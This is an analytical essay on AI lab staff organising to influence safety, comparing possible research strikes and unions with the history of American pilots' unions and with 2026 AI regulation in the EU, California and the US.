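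The organisers hope more than half of the office will vote. A turnout like that would show much more than the 98% did, because it would include people who never joined the union. Even if they win, Google will only have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. To win their ethical demands, they would need another form of pressure, and some of them have considered a research strike.

### Research strikes

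Workers told the Guardian, as quoted in Obsolete, that if Google refused their demands they might withhold major improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model, while continuing minor updates. According to Nolan, the CWU described research strikes as part of the campaign, but nobody has publicly confirmed that one has taken place.

A small research strike could stay hidden for a while. Suppose a team runs ten experiments a month, and two succeed on average. If strikers suppress half of the successes, the team will report about one a month. Even without a strike, the team would have one success or none in more than a third of months, so its manager would have little reason for suspicion. But after six months, the team would have reported about six successes instead of twelve, and chance alone would produce so few only about 3% of the time.

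By then the manager would know something was wrong, though not whether the cause was a strike, weak ideas or poor data. The strikers would also have misled colleagues about their results for months. If they hid findings about a model's dangers along with findings that could improve it, they would damage safety work too.

### Influence on training and release

A research strike would directly disrupt model development. Most campaigns so far have been about something else, usually a customer, a chief executive or a law, so it is unsurprising that they changed few decisions about training or release. Past campaigns don't show whether staff would win a demand such as three more weeks of testing, because no large group has publicly made one like it and threatened to stop work.

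Staff came closest to affecting the models themselves in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan attributes these steps partly to the growing concern staff had expressed in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". But the break-in gave the companies a strong reason to pause whatever their staff thought, and OpenAI was training a more powerful model a month after the letter.

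Governments had a clearer effect on releases that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 and delayed its full release after officials raised concerns about its abilities. No staff campaign has publicly held back a finished model. People who think institutions must come first can reasonably cite this contrast, although officials acted partly on the results of tests that lab staff know how to run.

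Contracts are also easier for staff to oppose than training runs. A military contract is a single decision involving a named customer, and outsiders can understand the moral objection to it. A company can usually give up one customer without changing its business. A training run may last for months in secret, and the company's future revenue depends on the model it produces. Many employees joined the lab to build such models, so organisers would first have to persuade their own colleagues.

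### How long the leverage will last

Staff can threaten to stop work only while the lab needs them to do it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

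These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents can do half of a researcher's job. A person still has to decide what to study and whether the answer is right, and many of the most valuable projects take weeks. But agents can weaken a strike without replacing whole researchers.

Suppose a team of 100 spends half its time on tasks that take two to four hours and hands all of them to agents. Agents completed 23% of these tasks in March and 46% by October, which would save about 12% and 23% of the team's work, ignoring the time spent checking the results. The team could therefore have lost 12 people in March, or 23 by October, and still done as much as it did before it had agents.

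The 23 strikers would still hurt the lab, because it would return to its old pace and fall behind competitors that also have agents. If all 100 went on strike, nobody would assign the agents' tasks or check their work, and most of the research would stop too. Automation therefore weakens small strikes long before it weakens a strike by nearly everyone. Only OpenAI's staff, in 2023, have reached that level of support, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

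OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Engineers who monitor runs may therefore lose their leverage before those who deploy the finished model. That would be unfortunate for safety, because someone monitoring a run is well placed to notice a problem early and ask for a halt.

Automation could make the remaining experts more powerful for a time. If agents do the routine work, a lab's progress will depend more on the few people who choose its research directions, so losing one of them will set the lab back more. But they will probably be the richest and most senior staff, who can often get what they want from management without a union.

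The DeepMind organisers had worked for 21 months without winning recognition when they applied to the CAC. OpenAI is aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after that application. Labs often miss their targets, and an automated researcher may still need human supervision for years. But a union that wins recognition in 2027 would need to negotiate quickly, while its members are still hard to replace, to get a lasting right to refuse unsafe work. Once a lab can carry on without its researchers, they could no longer slow it down by stopping work, though they could still warn a regulator or the public about its failures.

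## Which institutions would have to exist first

American pilots had federal licences before they had a union, but a lasting independent accident investigator and confidential reporting schemes came decades after the union. This history only partly fits the view that institutions must come first, which predicts that a pilots' union would have had little effect on safety until regulators and investigators were in place.

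### The order of events in American aviation

| Year | What happened | Years from ALPA's founding |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Congress tells the Department of Commerce to license pilots and investigate crashes | 5 before |
| 1931 | Pilots found ALPA | 0 |
| 1933 | A federal labour board limits pilots to 85 flying hours a month | 2 after |
| 1936 | Congress extends the Railway Labor Act to airlines | 5 after |
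| 1938 | Congress creates an independent Air Safety Board | 7 after |
| 1940 | President Roosevelt abolishes the board | 9 after |
| 1967 | The NTSB starts work | 36 after |
| 1976 | NASA starts collecting confidential reports | 45 after |
| 1994 | American Airlines tries out joint review of reports with its pilots' union and the FAA | 63 after |
| 2000 | Congress passes AIR21, which protects aviation staff who refuse illegal work | 69 after |

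Federal pilot licences had existed for about four years by 1931, but pilots still had no safe way to refuse a flight when an employer wanted the mail delivered in a storm. The Air Line Pilots Association's *A History of Achievement* (2011) calls this pressure "pilot pushing" and describes companies that treated pilots as expendable. In 1931 David Behncke, who flew for a predecessor of United Airlines, met 23 other pilots in Chicago to launch the union. More than half of the 24 later died in aircraft accidents.

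The union got results within a few years, winning the 85-hour limit in 1933 and persuading several airlines by 1936 that they needed air traffic control centres. This history comes from ALPA itself, which probably overstates its own share. But the hours limit predates any independent air safety body, and the union relied on a government labour board to make it binding.

The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) then set up a three-member Air Safety Board inside the new authority that regulated airlines, and required the board to work independently of it. The board investigated crashes and could publish its recommendations. One member had to be an active airline pilot when nominated, with at least 3,000 hours on scheduled flights. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* reported that Roosevelt appointed two licensed transport pilots. One of them, Tom Hardin, was a vice-president of ALPA. The union supported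 the act, but its own history dates its campaign for an independent board only from 1940, so its role in designing this one is uncertain.

No member of the board could own shares in an aviation business. A similar rule for an AI board would make it hard to fill a seat reserved for a working researcher, who would have to sell any vested shares and forfeit any unvested ones.

Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board in June 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines' routes and fares. ALPA lobbied against the change and lost. Time reported that airlines had flown a record 15 months without an accident before the change and had had four fatal accidents since. A few months is too short a period to show that abolishing the board caused the crashes, and the board had existed for less than two years, so it may not deserve much credit for the earlier record.

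ALPA campaigned for another independent board for 26 years, until Congress created the NTSB in 1966. Meanwhile, it worked with the existing investigators. It hired its first safety engineer in 1944, and from 1951 it had safety representatives in every pilot group. In 1955 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in New Mexico, and investigators blamed the crew. Larry DeCelles, a TWA pilot and ALPA member, spent years on the case, and ALPA credits him with proving that a faulty compass was responsible. The Civil Aeronautics Board never adopted that explanation, but it dropped its criticism of the crew and in 1960 recorded the reason the plane went off course as unknown. A persistent union expert could therefore change a finding even though the board also regulated the industry.

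Confidential reporting took almost as long to establish. ALPA's president, Clarence Sayen, warned in 1954 that pilots weren't reporting dangerous events because they feared punishment, and proposed immunity for those who did. In 1960 the FAA tried this for six months. Pilots sent reports of near misses to the Flight Safety Foundation, a private body, which passed on only statistical summaries. NASA's permanent reporting scheme opened 22 years after Sayen's proposal.

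Such institutions don't take decades to build. NASA's scheme opened 16 months after the TWA crash near Washington that prompted it, and Congress acted on pilot fatigue within 18 months of the Colgan crash. The gaps were long because the union had workable proposals well before disasters created enough political support for them.

So the history supports a weaker version of the claim that institutions must come first. From early on, ALPA's gains depended on a government that could make rules and settle labour disputes. But it didn't need an independent investigator or a reporting scheme to start work, and it spent much of its first half-century asking for both.

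### What each of the five functions needs

| Function | What it cannot do without | What merely helps | What exists for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing refusals | Protection from dismissal that someone outside the company enforces | A personal licence and detailed safety rules | General employment law, with many gaps; no right to stop a release |
| Protecting reports | A recipient whom staff trust not to punish them | A union seat on the committee that reviews reports | Official channels in the EU and California; nothing like NASA's scheme |
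| Joining investigations | An investigator that can demand evidence and will admit staff | The union's own engineers | No such investigator |
| Influencing rules | A legislature or regulator that can bind companies | A reserved seat on advisory bodies | Binding rules in the EU and some states; voluntary promises at federal level in the US |
| Bargaining for terms | An employer that must negotiate, or agrees to | Skills that are hard to replace | Ordinary labour law; no union contract at a frontier lab |

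In the table, a licence is helpful for refusals but not essential. A captain's authority depends heavily on one, but pilots in 1931 were licensed and still afraid to refuse. Until AIR21 in 2000, they relied mainly on union contracts to get their jobs back. A just-cause clause could protect an AI evaluator's job in the same way, though the lab could still ask someone else to approve the release.

A reporting scheme can work without a union, as NASA's does. In the EU and California, the people who receive reports about AI labs work for, or pass information to, the authorities that enforce the law. This suits an employee who wants to expose a violation by the company much better than an engineer who made a mistake.

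Of the functions a union could serve, having staff join investigations of AI failures depends most on a new public institution, because nobody is conducting such investigations. A union could study a failure by itself, but the lab would hold the logs and could refuse to share them.

Influencing rules requires the least preparation. OpenAI's researchers have already helped to change the company's position on state laws without a union or an official seat. Bargaining doesn't need an AI regulator either, since labour law already provides the procedures, but staff still lack recognition by an employer.

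### What AI regulators can do

The EU's AI Office has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model and order its developer to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU can also cut off access to its market, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), and investigators may interview a lab's staff. A union could advise an employee before such an interview even if the lab didn't recognise the union.

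The office used these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose the greatest risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

The EU's AI Office may not have enough people. McNeil reports that the EU was adding 38 staff to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. A panel of 60 independent experts will assist them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even the NTSB relies on airlines and unions for technical help, so the AI Office will probably need help from people inside the labs.

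*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure European Commission system through which employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can report violations of the AI Act, anonymously if they like. A researcher in San Francisco might be able to use it too, but European law would offer little protection against an American employer. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, who founded an initiative for AI whistleblowers, sees a similar gap in the United States, where regulators accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who send them.

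California relies more on the companies. Labs design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, and the state checks what they say, an approach Ziosi calls "trust but verify." New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support safety testing, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Outside investigators would need this kind of computing power to rerun a model after an accident.

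In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on outside checks of AI. One sets criteria for approving organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group objected that the state was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

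State officials want to go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations from November that are not yet law. The state, not the companies, would write baseline standards, and outsiders would test models throughout training and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The statement names four outside experts who advised on it, none of whom represents lab staff. By contrast, ALPA co-chaired the committee when the FAA rewrote its fatigue rules.

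A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier companies (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The commission would be closer to a dedicated regulator like the FAA than anything in the governor's recommendations. But if it both wrote the rules and investigated failures, it would have the same conflict of interest that the Department of Commerce had in 1926.

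The federal government relies mostly on AI companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was unclear at the signing how anyone would enforce it.

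None of the reported steps gives staff a role. An auditor hired by management may see only the documents and people that management chooses. A staff association could ask for private interviews with the auditor and for the right to send its own comments to the board committee.

Federal officials also test some models before release. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The White House later drew up a broader framework for vetting models, but participation is voluntary and the public can't read the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government can still hold back a model in practice, as Anthropic and OpenAI found that summer. But a secret framework is of little use to evaluators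 who want to refuse an unsafe release, because they can't cite rules they haven't seen.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models and publishes some of the results. It is a research body, not a regulator, so it depends on labs for access and can't delay a release. Its tests could still help staff, because an evaluator whose manager dismissed a worrying result would be in a stronger position if the institute had found the same thing.

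### Rights that need no licence

Workers in other industries have gained a say over safety without a captain's authority or a personal licence. Extending some of their rights to AI labs would be easier than setting up a licensing system.

#### Safety representatives in Britain

Under British regulations of 1977, a recognised union can appoint safety representatives from among the staff. They may investigate hazards and complaints, inspect the workplace every three months, and speak for employees when government inspectors visit, but they can't order anyone to stop work. The employer must give them paid time for this work and show them relevant documents. If two of them ask for a safety committee, the employer has to set one up.

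If the two unions at DeepMind win recognition, they will gain these rights without having to negotiate for them. But the regulations concern employees' own safety at work. A representative could inspect a server room with faulty wiring, but couldn't demand test results for a model that might help someone attack a hospital. Parliament would have to extend the regulations to cover dangers that a company's products pose to the public.

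Safety committees seem to reduce injuries. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl, compared British factories using a 1990 survey. Where unions chose all the staff members of a joint safety committee, there were 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than where management made the arrangements alone. The comparison allowed for other differences between the factories, but employers who are already careful may be more willing to accept such a committee.

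#### Miners who accompany inspectors

American miners have had stronger rights since the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. A representative of the miners may accompany the government inspector, and the company must pay one representative for the time. Two miners are enough to choose a representative, with or without a union. Miners can also request an immediate inspection in writing. A miner fired for complaining can return to work while the case continues, as long as the case isn't frivolous.

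This last right would be valuable to an AI researcher, particularly one on a visa that ends soon after dismissal. The right to accompany inspectors would also be useful, because a researcher could show a visiting official which test logs to open, or point out that the company had left a model off its list. But while the mine safety agency inspects every underground mine at least four times a year, no agency regularly inspects AI labs, so staff would have nobody to accompany.

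In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), Alison Morantz studied American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Unionised mines had substantially fewer serious injuries and roughly 30% to 80% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. All the miners had the same legal rights, so the difference suggests that these rights work better when a union helps people use them. The study doesn't measure what the rights achieve by themselves. Unionised mines also reported more minor injuries, probably because their workers were more willing to report them.

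#### German works councils

In Germany, employees at any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, and they don't need a union to do so. The employer must get the council's agreement on subjects such as working time, accident prevention and technology that monitors employees. If they can't agree, a panel with a neutral chair decides. The council also takes part in official safety inspections and accident investigations, but it can't call a strike.

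Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI has been entitled to an outside expert at the company's expense. The law covers AI that affects the employees themselves, so it doesn't give the council a say over what an AI company sells. But a company-funded independent expert would also help staff at a lab, since an engineer who builds one part of a model may be unable to judge the rest.

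The evidence that works councils change much is weaker than the evidence on safety committees. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed studies of works councils and of employees on company boards. It found no effect or small positive effects on most outcomes for workers and firms, partly because the laws give workers little real authority. The review dealt mainly with pay, productivity and job stability, so it provides little evidence about hazards to the public. Frontier labs also do most of their research outside Germany, and a council at a Munich sales office would have no say over a training run in California.

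#### Professional associations

A professional association needs neither recognition nor a new law. The atomic scientists who organised in 1945 had no contract and no right to refuse work, but within a year they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. They had much less success against the arms race that followed and couldn't stop the development of the hydrogen bomb.

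American nurses built their institutions in a different order from pilots. They founded a national association in 1896, won the first state registration laws in 1903, and endorsed collective bargaining only in 1946. The registration laws passed partly because nurses already had an organisation to write the bills and lobby for them. AI staff could likewise start with an association that drafted standards for testing and release before anyone had to follow them.

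Nurses also show that staff will organise over risks that fall more on the people they serve than on themselves. In 1999 a nurses' union in California won a law limiting the number of patients per nurse. The limit also made the work easier and created jobs, which must have helped attract support. An AI union would find it easier to win longer testing if that also meant fewer night shifts for the people doing the tests.

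### Law first or staff first

A government could start with a law that requires labs to preserve records, opens a confidential reporting scheme to all their staff, and gives an independent investigator the power to demand evidence. Staff would then elect representatives who could accompany officials and take part in investigations. The law would cover every lab under the government's authority, including those where nobody wants a union. The first researcher to speak up would be protected without having to persuade hundreds of colleagues to form a union.

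The main objection is that such a law may come too late or may not last. California's register of auditors isn't due until more than two years after the governor signed the law. While legislators are deciding, labs can send lobbyists and technical experts, but unorganised staff have nobody to speak for them. People who advise governments also often move to the labs. Of those who worked on the study Ziosi co-wrote, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, though a third went to the California office that receives incident reports. A president can also undo what Congress has set up, as Roosevelt did in 1940.

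Suppose staff organise first. They form an association across several labs, agree on a few minimum standards and choose representatives. Where they can win recognition, they negotiate protection for anyone who refuses unsafe work. They use whatever influence they have to press for an investigator and a reporting scheme, as ALPA did.

AI staff have already begun to do some of this. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. The California auditing bill that OpenAI backed after pressure from its staff has since become law. California might have passed it anyway, but a major company's support made it harder for opponents to argue that the industry couldn't cope with it. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter also asked for public institutions. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan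 that agreement among so many people at rival companies was "striking".

The main objection to starting with staff is that nobody can be sure how they will use their power. The most influential researchers are very well paid, and their colleagues didn't elect them. Some want stricter laws, but the OpenAI staff who brought back Sam Altman weakened a board that was meant to check the company. The FAA can overrule a pilots' union when the union is wrong. An association of AI researchers in the United States would face no comparable regulator, so its members' caution would matter a great deal.

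Some steps avoid both objections because they don't require the other side to act first. Staff can form an association without a law, and a government can open a confidential reporting scheme without a union. The reporting scheme would be easier to justify to sceptics of unions, since it lets staff warn others without giving them a veto. An investigative body with seats for elected staff would have to come later because it needs both a law and a union.

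### Aviation's decades and AI's timetable

Pilots could wait because airlines kept needing them, but AI labs may not need their technical staff for as long. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

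Other forecasters expect a much slower change. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

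These dates partly concern different events. AI could replace AI researchers many years before it outperforms good lawyers, accountants and therapists, so someone could accept both 2027 for the researchers and 2047 for everyone else. But the AI Futures Project's odds for virtually all tasks conflict with the panel's answers. The panel also answered in April and May, before several months of rapid progress.

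If the panel is right and researchers remain hard to replace for another twenty years, lab staff have about as much time as passed between Sayen's proposal for pilots and NASA's scheme. They could build an association, win recognition at one lab after another, and still be hard to replace when Congress created an investigator.

If the AI Futures Project is right, only a few of these steps can happen in time. Staff could found an association in weeks and start using the EU's reporting channel immediately. A recognised union might negotiate a first contract during 2027. New laws would mostly come later. An ordinary bill that California passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, although an urgent bill passed with a two-thirds majority could take effect at once. NASA's confidential reporting scheme opened 16 months after the TWA crash, and a government that began work on such a scheme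 today and took the same time would start receiving reports in April 2028.
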